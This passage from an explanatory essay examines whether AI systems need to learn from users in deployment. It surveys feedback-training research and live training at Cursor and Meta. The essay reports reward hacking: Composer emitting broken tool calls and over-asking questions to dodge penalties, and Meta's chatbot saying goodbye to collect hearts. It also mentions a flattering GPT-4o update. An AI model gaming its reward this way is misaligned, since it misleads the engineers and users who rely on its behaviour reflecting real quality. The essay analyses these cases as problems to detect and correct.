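Qian and colleagues also replaced the simulated user with real people in two of the games. The small model did better with them, scoring 0.78 in the guessing game instead of 0.61. GPT-4o, playing the user, had mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. The skill therefore transferred to real users, even though the simulated user didn't behave like them. The mismatch did no harm here because the players were more helpful than the simulated user, but that might not be true of a customer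 with a delayed flight.

Companies can also pay for experience. Reed accepts in a footnote that an AI company could build factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he argues that this would be slow and expensive, and that the mix of tasks in the economy may keep changing as AI spreads. These are good reasons to expect deployment to be cheaper, but they don't show that it is the only source of the data. Recordings of experts have a serious gap, because they don't show the situations that a model's own mistakes lead to. A company could fill some of that gap by paying people to work with the model before release.

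The debate since then has mostly been about speed. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* agrees with Reed and suggests that a slower race could be good. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) considers the worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such bottlenecks will slow an intelligence explosion but probably won't stop it from accelerating. This contradicts Reed on how much a shortage of data matters, but it does not show that the missing data are unnecessary or that they have to come from users.

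### Software, shopping and elections

Software repair gives little support to the first premise. Developers have copies of the software to practise on, tests to run and a huge written record of earlier repairs. Reed is right that passing the tests is different from satisfying a maintainer, but maintainers have accepted and rejected changes in public for years, often with reasons. AI companies also write a lot of software, so they can watch their own engineers use a model before releasing it. Customer feedback would add useful examples, but it wouldn't be the only source of them.

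Ordering on a website seemed to be a strong example for Patel's case, but he thinks training on cloned sites may soon solve computer use. Live sites will still differ from the clones. A shop might redesign its checkout overnight or sell out of a product in blue, but an agent can usually read the new page and adapt during the session. The agent also needs to ask which shade of blue the buyer meant. *UserRL*'s travel results suggest that a model can practise asking such questions with simulated customers, at least when somebody has specified the customers' preferences beforehand.

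The case for learning in deployment is strongest for running an election campaign, though some parts of a campaign are easier to repeat than the whole. For example, a campaign can send two versions of a letter to random halves of a mailing list and compare the donations. Records of thousands of earlier elections show what happened, but not what a different strategy would have achieved. Combining the parts while an opponent reacts to each move is much harder to practise, so if any skill requires real attempts, this one probably does.

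Patel asks how an AI could become as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, but general intelligence may not require that much political skill. Most people we consider generally intelligent would lose a Senate race badly. If general intelligence means having a broad range of skills, competent campaign work may be enough, and much of that is writing, budgeting and reading polls. If it means learning quickly, the system has to improve quickly once a campaign begins, but it could in principle have learned how to do that elsewhere.

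### Contact with the world without users

An argument for learning from the world can also easily turn into an argument for learning from users. In the election, the candidate is the user but the voters decide the result, so the user may love a strategy that loses by ten points.

Some systems could learn from the world without any users. A laboratory robot can mix two compounds, measure what they produce and choose the next experiment without anyone commenting on its work. A trading system can place an order and record the profit or loss. It can't replay the trading day, so it faces the problem that Patel describes, but more feedback from users wouldn't help. If Patel and Reed are right, such systems need real attempts, and a company could make those attempts itself. Reed suggests that AI companies may do best by taking over one industry at a time and running the businesses. An AI company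 that owned the bakery would learn which loaf people keep buying, even if none of the customers had used its model.

Deployment is still an attractive way to get this contact, because customers pay for it and bring problems that no designer of exercises would have thought of. Patel points out that an AI company uses 30% to 50% of its computing power to run models for users, and that this currently does little to improve the models. That is a strong argument that learning from deployment would help.

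To show that deployment is necessary, advocates would need to identify a skill that depends on information only users have. One candidate is knowledge of the users themselves, including what they meant by a request and whether the result suited their purpose. A user may be the only source of this knowledge about herself, but she can usually explain what she wants during the session. The general skill of finding out what people want could be learned from paid testers or, as *UserRL* begins to show, from simulated ones. Testers are a less convincing substitute when the results of advice take months to appear and the person receiving it has something to lose, as the owner of a failing business does. Even then, a company could follow a few hundred real owners in a paid trial, so the argument for a wide release is mainly about scale.

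In Patel's forecast for the end of 2027, users play a small part. Someone works with an AI for a week and then gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the company trains the underlying model to reproduce what the AI learned that week. The AI may learn much of this from the work itself, and the user's rating determines whether the model keeps it.

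## How users' replies become training data

Premise 2 was that users' behaviour carries useful information in a form that training can exploit. Much of the research on it uses WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations between ordinary people and ChatGPT. The people got free access in exchange for sharing what they wrote. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the users' messages into five types:

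| Type of message | Share of all messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at the same task, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Excluding opening requests, 36% of user messages ask for another attempt and give feedback, such as "give me 20 more make them creative". These messages average 272 characters, compared with 725 for a first request, and make up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn. Praise is rare because satisfied users often leave without replying, so a system that learned only from praise would have very little data.

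The figures are less precise than they look. One user asked what it means to wear a hood in an invented world, then asked how different social classes there interpret the practice. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback because it reveals something the user would have liked in the first answer. But the user may have been happy with that answer and just had another question. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a way to personalise a model without changing its weights, allows for follow-ups that move a task forward without correcting anything.

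Computers also have trouble telling the two apart. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and tested how well GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o, found the feedback in them. The model found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

Some evidence of users' preferences comes from how they read an answer, as well as from what they write in reply. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read models' answers. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%.

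In 2019, well before ChatGPT, Hancock and colleagues built a chatbot that learned from its conversation partners' reactions. In 2023 Pang and colleagues used clues such as the length of a user's reply to measure satisfaction. Jin and colleagues argue that such signals used to be hard to extract, and that modern language models make this much easier because they can interpret a complaint and identify what the user wants. *WildFeedback* (2024) made this feedback easier to use by selecting about 20,000 WildChat conversations, roughly 3% of the total, in which users showed dissatisfaction or asked for corrections.

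### Three ways to learn from one reply

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, give the example of a user who tells an AI agent, "you should have checked the file first." Suppose she had asked what time her shop closes on Fridays, and the agent guessed, "The shop closes at 5 pm," instead of checking the file on her computer that lists the opening hours. There are three main ways to use her reply to update the agent's weights.

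The simplest method is to reduce the reply to a *reward*. Wang and colleagues show the answer and the reply to a judge model several times and take the majority vote of +1, −1 or 0. Here the reward would be −1, so the policy-gradient rule would make the answer less likely. Suppose the agent would have guessed 5 pm with probability 0.70, guessed 6 pm with probability 0.20 and opened the file with probability 0.10. If each option has its own adjustable score, the baseline is zero and the step size is 1, one update changes these probabilities to 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. The bad guess loses 11 percentage points, but 8 of them go to the other guess. The reward reflects the user's dissatisfaction but not what she said about files.

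The second method keeps that content by asking for a *rewrite*. The model reads the request, its own answer and the user's reply, and produces a better answer, in which it opens the file and reports that the shop closes at 8 pm. The rewrite and the original form a pair, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the rewrite without a separate reward model. In the version that Jin and colleagues use, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

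L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p)) − log (π(y⁻ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p)) ] )

The published formula omits the leading minus sign, which is needed for training to minimise the loss. Here x is the conversation up to the request, y⁺ is the rewrite, y⁻ is the original answer, and the persona p is a short description of what this user likes. π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from the start of training. The first logarithm is therefore positive if training has made the rewrite more likely than it was, and the second is positive if it has done so for the original answer. The number β sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap between the two logarithms. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the scaled gap into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula for annotators' choices.

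At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the rewrite four times as likely and the original a quarter as likely, the gap between the log ratios is log 16, or about 2.77. With β at 0.1, the loss is then about 0.56. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall even while the rewrite becomes less likely, as long as the original's probability shrinks by a larger factor.

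The user's reply shaped the rewrite but is not in this formula, so the model has to learn to produce something similar from the request alone, before the user complains.

The third method, *self-distillation*, skips the rewrite. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, by a team from ETH Zurich, MIT and the University of Zurich, starts from the fact that a model usually does better after a user has pointed out a mistake. The researchers give the model the request again, this time with the user's reply o labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. They then compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of its original answer with and without the reply:

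Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Aᵢ replaces reward minus baseline in the policy-gradient rule and has a separate value for each token. In the shop example, the agent had a 0.9 probability of starting with a guess. If that falls to 0.09 once the model has read the user's complaint, the first word of "The shop closes at 5 pm" gets a value of log 0.1, or about −2.3. Most of the correction applies to this word, where the agent went wrong. The next few words get values near zero because a sentence that starts with a guess continues in much the same way whether or not the model has read the complaint.

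The same update can also be written as a loss:

L = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two match. The bar means that training treats the better-informed version of the model as a fixed target. Because the comparison covers every possible next token, it directly raises the probability of the token that would begin opening the file. The researchers' experiments used the per-token values, which take less computation and give the same update on average when the model wrote the answer itself.

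All these methods depend on the model interpreting the reply correctly. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes agents that look back over a task and write hints for themselves. Roughly a third of the hints were wrong or empty. The method suits mistakes that an agent can recognise afterwards, such as a badly formed command.

What the agent learns also depends on what the user writes. If she had told it, "It closes at eight," the rewrite might only give that time, and self-distillation would make "8 pm" more likely too. The agent would have learned her shop's closing time, which wouldn't help its next user, and it might not have become any more likely to check files.

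### What the feedback added in RLHI

RLHI, the method from Jin and colleagues, has two versions. Both train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, and both use a persona of up to five points that a language model writes from the user's earlier messages. One version trains on pairs of original and rewritten answers. In the other, which works even if the user never replied, the model writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them taking the persona into account, and the best and worst become the training pair.

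WildChat contains users' conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers didn't want to train on ChatGPT's text, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers. As a result, a user's complaint is attached to an answer the user never saw. For example, somebody who wrote "i said 2000 + word" might have had no reason to complain about Llama's essay.

The researchers also filtered the data heavily. They kept English-speaking users with 3 to 100 conversations and used a language model to select those who gave meaningful feedback. They dropped any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, then removed pairs if the original was very short or poor, or if the two scores were far apart. The rewrite version was trained on data from 1,268 users. A training set of the same size from only 10 users gave worse results, which suggests that variety helps.

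To measure the results, Jin and colleagues took 100 users and held back the last five conversations of each. OpenAI's o3 model read a summary of what the user liked, compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original one, and decided which the user would prefer. The team also ran two standard tests of instruction following, AlpacaEval 2.0 (here with a correction for answer length) and Arena-Hard. All the scores are percentages:

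| Training | Overall user score | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with feedback (RLHI) | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards based on the persona (RLHI) | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Compared with no training, the rewrite version gained 19.5 points on the user score. The version in the second row, where the model answers the request again without seeing its first attempt or the user's reply, gained 13.8 points, about 70% of that total. The users' feedback accounts for the other 5.7 points.

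The feedback added only 0.5 and 1.2 points on the standard tests. Its advantage on AlpacaEval was much larger without the length correction, 38.5% against 31.0%, so the model seems to have learned from users, among other things, to write longer answers. The reward version shows a similar pattern. Knowing the user raised the personalisation score from 52.7 to 61.0 but made little difference to the standard tests. We should expect this if replies mainly teach a model what particular people want.

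The rewrite version's overall score rose further, to 54.9, when the model could also read a persona while answering. The instruction-following score fell from 45.5 to 44.5.

Jin and colleagues also had ten people each judge 50 exchanges without knowing which model had written which answer. The judges preferred the rewrite version to the untrained Llama 72.6% of the time and the reward version 74.0% of the time. This supports the finding from o3's ratings that training improved the model. But it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed, because the reported comparisons are with the untrained model, not the one trained on rewriting without feedback.

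Much of the improvement came from filtering. Without it, the rewrite version gained only 2.5 points on the user evaluation and 3.3 on the standard tests. The paper's text gives the filtered gains as 23.4 and 17.7 points, which don't match its tables, but with either set of figures, most of the gain depends on filtering. The reward model may be separating useful pairs from bad ones, in which case the improvement still comes from users' feedback. Filtering may also train the model toward the reward model's own preferences, since a pair is kept only if the reward model doesn't score the original higher. The rewrites made without feedback went through the same pipeline, so the 5.7-point difference is the best estimate of what users contributed.

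The most interesting result for general skill is an improvement in reasoning. No public dataset shows real users correcting a model's mathematics, so Jin and colleagues simulated the corrections. They took 10,000 wrong solutions from a collection in which people had marked every step as right or wrong, and wrote replies such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error," which never gave the right answer. Training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of advanced science, rose from 26.3% to 33.1%, although the training conversations were all about mathematics.

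Jin and colleagues describe this feedback as lightweight and realistic. It is brief, but finding the first wrong step in a competition problem takes skill, and many people who ask a chatbot for help with one couldn't do it. The reasoning results show that a small model can learn from being told where it went wrong, but they lack a comparison with rewriting alone, which produced most of the improvement elsewhere. It is still unclear whether ordinary users could provide this feedback and how much of the gain depended on it.

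### Learning from the reply directly

The self-distillation experiments are in one way cleaner evidence for premise 2, because there is no reward model to supply lessons of its own. The Zurich and MIT team took the 14,000 *WildFeedback* conversations in which the user had replied at least once, which gave them about 50,000 replies. They trained four small open models on them. For Qwen3-8B, every score improved:

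| Test | Before | After | After training on unselected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The last column comes from the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat. Training on these still helped a little with following instructions, but it no longer improved mathematics or knowledge. Results also varied by model. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding, while two models from the Olmo3 family changed little on most tests. The researchers think the method works best when a model can already interpret users' replies reliably.

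The team tested whether the models were simply learning from ChatGPT's answers, which were also in the data, by training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell by half, to 18.9%. Users had complained about many of the answers, some of which came from older and weaker models.

The researchers also looked at which words the method rewards and penalises. When a user asks for a more formal version of a work email, words like "Hey" and "Quick" receive large negative values. When the user asks for the product of 27 and 4, the values stay close to zero across the email. A user's reply that is unrelated to the answer therefore has little effect on the model's weights, which is useful when 40% of messages are new requests.

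The same paper reports much faster learning with simulated users with consistent tastes. One liked concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, a judge model chose the trained version of Qwen3-4B over the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style. In another test, they introduced three compatible preferences in sequence, and the model retained the earlier ones as it learned each new one.

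Under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model interprets those replies, the difference in log-probability for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. Self-distillation then amounts to maximising that reward, whether the user wants accuracy or flattery.

### Combining votes and hints

Wang and colleagues combine the yes/no reward with a form of self-distillation. Their judge model votes on each answer and also decides whether the user's reply contains a real correction. "Thanks, looks good" gets a vote and nothing more. A reply about checking the file also becomes a short hint, and the same model with the hint in its prompt serves as the teacher. The two losses are added with equal weight:

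L = L_reward + L_hint

A vague hint can push the teacher's probabilities so far from the model's own that training becomes unstable. The researchers therefore generate several hints and choose the one that makes the teacher and model agree most about which tokens are likely. They also cap how much any single token can change.

They tested this on OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, with language models in the role of the users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. In each session the user assigned a task without mentioning the preference, then complained if necessary. The researchers counted the sessions it took before the agent's first answer was right three times in a row:

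| Method | One model for all three users | Separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes in an external memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints contain more information than votes, but learning from hints alone was slowest. Wang and colleagues point out that hints are much less frequent, since the agent gets one only when a reply says what to change. Combining hints and votes worked clearly better than written notes when the three users shared a model, but only slightly better when each had a separate one. That small advantage weakens the case that a personal assistant has to change its weights to learn its owner's habits, although notes take up space in the context and trained weights don't.

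The preferences were also very simple. The simulated student objected to bold text and numbered lists, and the teaching assistant accepted any grading longer than 100 tokens. An agent could meet both demands without getting better at mathematics or grading. Wang and colleagues also trained agents to use tools and operate a computer. Scoring each step as well as the final result raised performance from 0.19 to 0.25 on tool use and from 0.31 to 0.33 on computer use. But the feedback in those tasks came from programs and screens, so the gains don't show whether agents can learn from users' replies.

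### When feedback made models worse

Liu and colleagues are the most sceptical of these researchers. They first used only whether feedback was positive or negative, training two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, towards answers that users had praised and away from answers they had criticised. On WildBench, a set of long and difficult requests from real users, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, and to 24.3 after training on WildChat conversations. Mistral improved after training on WildChat, and its WildBench score hardly changed after training on LMSYS.

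One problem with training a model towards praised answers is that it would reinforce unsafe ones. In the LMSYS conversations, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model when it complied.

Liu and colleagues then used the content of complaints. They asked GPT-4o-mini, which was much stronger than most of the models in the logs, to write better answers, either from the user's complaint or from the original request alone. They fine-tuned Vicuna and Mistral on the results. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

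| Model and test | No training | New answers without feedback | New answers with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for testing. On WildBench it gave worse results than answers written from scratch, and it left Vicuna worse than it had been before any training. One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess what users want may stop following explicit instructions.

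### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the strength of the model that writes the improved answer. A user's complaint can help Llama revise its own answer by pointing out something it missed. But when GPT-4o-mini replaces an answer by Vicuna, it would probably have avoided the mistake without the complaint, and seeing the complaint mostly keeps its new answer close to Vicuna's bad first draft.

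Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, provide some evidence that users' feedback helps models correct their answers. They asked two models to revise answers that users had criticised in real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, fixed the user's problem 70% of the time without seeing the feedback and 89% of the time with it. Qwen3-8B improved from 26% to 53%.

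A more controlled version of the experiment used good answers with planted errors. For example, a command to delete a company's inactive accounts became a command to delete all its accounts. Qwen3-8B repaired 49% of a sample of such answers without help, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. Knowing only that an answer was wrong helped, but most of the improvement came from explanations of the problem or the fix. This supports methods that use the words of a reply over those that use only whether it is positive or negative.

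In these tests, the model revises a single answer with the feedback in view, so its weights never change. In the real conversations, a successful revision must also do what the user asked for, and a model that hasn't read the user's reply may have no way of knowing what that is. Human checks of those conversations agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The planted errors are better evidence because each has a known fix and the human checks agreed well with the scoring, but a language model wrote the feedback on them.

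Another source of disagreement is how widely a piece of feedback should apply, as with the cook who wanted less sugar in one cake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Training on the vegan rewrite without any context would teach the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. When the researchers had a model check the feedback, it judged that only 48% should apply to all future users with the same question. Jin and colleagues reduce this problem by including the user's persona in the training, so that the model can link the preference to that user. Liu and colleagues trained on the rewritten answer without a persona, which may partly explain why their models did worse on detailed requests.

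The training method matters too. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models to imitate the new answers, while RLHI also shows the model which answer to avoid. Jin and colleagues found that imitation alone did worse on their data. They also found that without its filter, RLHI gained only about 3 points, and Liu and colleagues had no comparable filter on their rewrites. On this reading, the optimistic study and the sceptical one have similar findings about raw feedback.

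The filter may discard useful feedback, though. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs of revisions from real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the user's problem. The judge chose that revision in 34% of cases for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. It tended to favour better style over corrections of substance, and it was less accurate on problems that a similar model couldn't fix alone. If reward models share this fault, a filter like the one in RLHI will remove some of the feedback that only a user could have provided. The scores in these papers may also understate the effect of feedback, because most come from language-model judges.

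Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that feedback may contain information that isn't in a model's weights, and that models therefore couldn't get it by learning from each other. If so, this would also support premise 1. But they offer this as speculation, and their planted errors are evidence against it, since the correct answers had come from another language model, OpenAI's o3. A stronger teacher model could have supplied those corrections without any user. The vegan does know something the model doesn't, but could have mentioned it in the request.

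Nearly all of this research used old conversations or simulated users. Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, and they think people will give more feedback once they know it has an effect. In such a system, a complaint would at least be about an answer the model itself had written.

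## What happened when products trained on live users

A few companies have trained models on the behaviour of people using their products. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has gone furthest. It repeatedly updates models already in use, then collects the next round of data from the updated versions. Meta has trained a chatbot on users' emoji reactions and an advertising tool on clicks, though in both cases it collected the data before training.

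### Code suggestions that users accept or ignore

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change and can suggest it whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. She accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Many of the suggestions were unwelcome, and a wrong one breaks her concentration.

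One solution is a separate filter that blocks suggestions the user will probably reject. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had one in 2022 that looked at 11 features of the situation, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Cursor changed the model itself, using the policy-gradient rule. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

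0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only if p is above 25%. The two rewards set this threshold without anyone having to model p. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

This simple form of the rule works only with data from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and watch what users do with it before updating it again. In September 2025, that took 1.5 to 2 hours.

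The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If people did the same amount of programming, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would make 790, of which users would accept about 303, and the number of rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. Fewer rejected suggestions make it easier to concentrate, but the improvement seems to come more from learning when not to make a suggestion than from learning to write better code.

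RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), part of the documentation for a set of RL tools, calls Tab the first successful use of online RL to improve a live service. That claim probably holds only for language models, since recommendation systems have learned from clicks and likes for years.

### A new coding agent every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, follows a user's instructions by reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post, why the company also wanted data from live use. Engineers can simulate the computer much more easily than the person giving Composer instructions, and a simulated user introduces errors.

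Each round of live training has five steps:

1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates from the rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through its coding tests to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version, and the next round begins.

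A round of Cursor's training takes about five hours, so the data come from the model version being updated or one very close to it. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data the signal is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. With live training, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes and, for example, 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, 81.8% would stay after, while a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to 9.7%. The post doesn't include margins of error, the number of users, or the length of the test.

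The gains are small, but whether an edit lasts is a better measure than whether the user presses Tab to accept it. Like the corrected code that Dong and colleagues used, an edit that lasts may still contain a bug that hasn't appeared yet.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes much larger improvements from more conventional training. Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, an open model, on code and then trained it with RL in simulated sessions. Its score on CursorBench, the company's own test, rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. A benchmark score and a survival rate for edits aren't directly comparable, but live training looks more like a final refinement than the main source of Composer's ability.

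Information from real use can also reach a model without any training on customers. CursorBench consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, whose requests are much shorter than those in public benchmarks. Their median length is 390 characters, compared with between 1,185 and 3,055 in the public benchmarks. Cursor learned from its employees' requests that a useful agent has to cope with vague instructions.

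### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are structured instructions that other software carries out. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

The policy-gradient rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the baseline is zero. On a task that Composer solves 30% of the time, genuine attempts average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training makes them less likely. Discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, because neither changes the weights. Training therefore never discourages broken calls, and they gain some of the probability that genuine attempts lose. On a task that Composer solves 70% of the time, genuine attempts average 0.4, so the incentive to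 make broken calls disappears. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this illustration, their reward would be −1, which is lower than the −0.4 average for genuine attempts on the harder task.

The other hack was harder to fix because the behaviour is sometimes right. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. A good programmer would also ask what "clean up the login page" means before changing anything. But the reward never discouraged Composer from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits dropped steeply. Engineers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

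Jackson and colleagues think that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores its data. But they also think hacking is less likely to succeed, because people trying to finish their work are less likely than a benchmark to accept a hack. They treat each hack as a bug report, and argue that if the reward accurately measures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model.

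That argument depends on already having a reward that captures what users want, which is the hardest part. The reward here didn't capture what users wanted from clarifying questions, and engineers found this out only by watching a separate measure. A reward hack that users enjoy would be even harder to spot, as OpenAI discovered in 2025 when it had to withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

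Simulated training has similar problems. At one point Composer 2 began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used no tool except the terminal. Cursor adds rewards to correct such habits. In both kinds of training, people were still deciding what the model should learn, so an account of AI becoming general through its users has to include the engineers who fix the rewards.

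### Hearts and clicks at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot on Love reactions, hearts that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team chose hearts because their meaning is clear and new users who give them are more likely to still be active in their second week.

The researchers first trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts users gave.

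Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight they gave to predicted hearts. Each version went to randomly chosen users and answered at least a million prompts. Unlike Cursor, Meta did not feed the results into further rounds of training.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Responses containing "bye" |
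|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase for the last version is clear, but the 9.7% increase for the middle one is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages don't mean much because such a score has no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points implies that annotators would prefer the answer from the model without hearts about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, but it conflicts with the paper's claim that the 28% increase came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

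The last column shows a case of reward hacking. People often give a heart as a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the largest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason, and sometimes answered several unclear messages in a row with a cheerful goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta's chatbot drifted towards asking too few questions because its reward happened to favour that, whereas Composer's reward had led it to ask too many.

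Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The results of RLUF, their name for the method, are therefore good evidence that training on user reactions can make a chatbot more likeable, but very little evidence that it can make one more capable.

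Clicks on advertisements are closer to a real-world consequence. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained AdLlama, a 7-billion-weight model that rewrites an advertiser's text. The advertiser chooses which versions to run. Meta already had records from advertisers who had tried several texts with the same image and target audience, so the researchers could compare the texts' click-through rates (the share of views that led to a click). They trained a reward model to predict which of two texts had the higher click-through rate, then used RL to train AdLlama to write texts that scored well, with a penalty for length.

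Here the advertiser uses the model, but the people who see the advertisement supply the reward.

In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or to a model that had only learned to imitate examples. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13% for that increase. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, though no more advertisements overall.

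Jiang and colleagues call this a single round of offline RL, since AdLlama learned from old advertisements and not from how its own texts performed. They suggest that repeated rounds could help a model keep up with trends or discover new ones. They acknowledge that clicks are a substitute for purchases, which are the real goal but too rare to give a clear signal.

### Whether the gains reached other tasks

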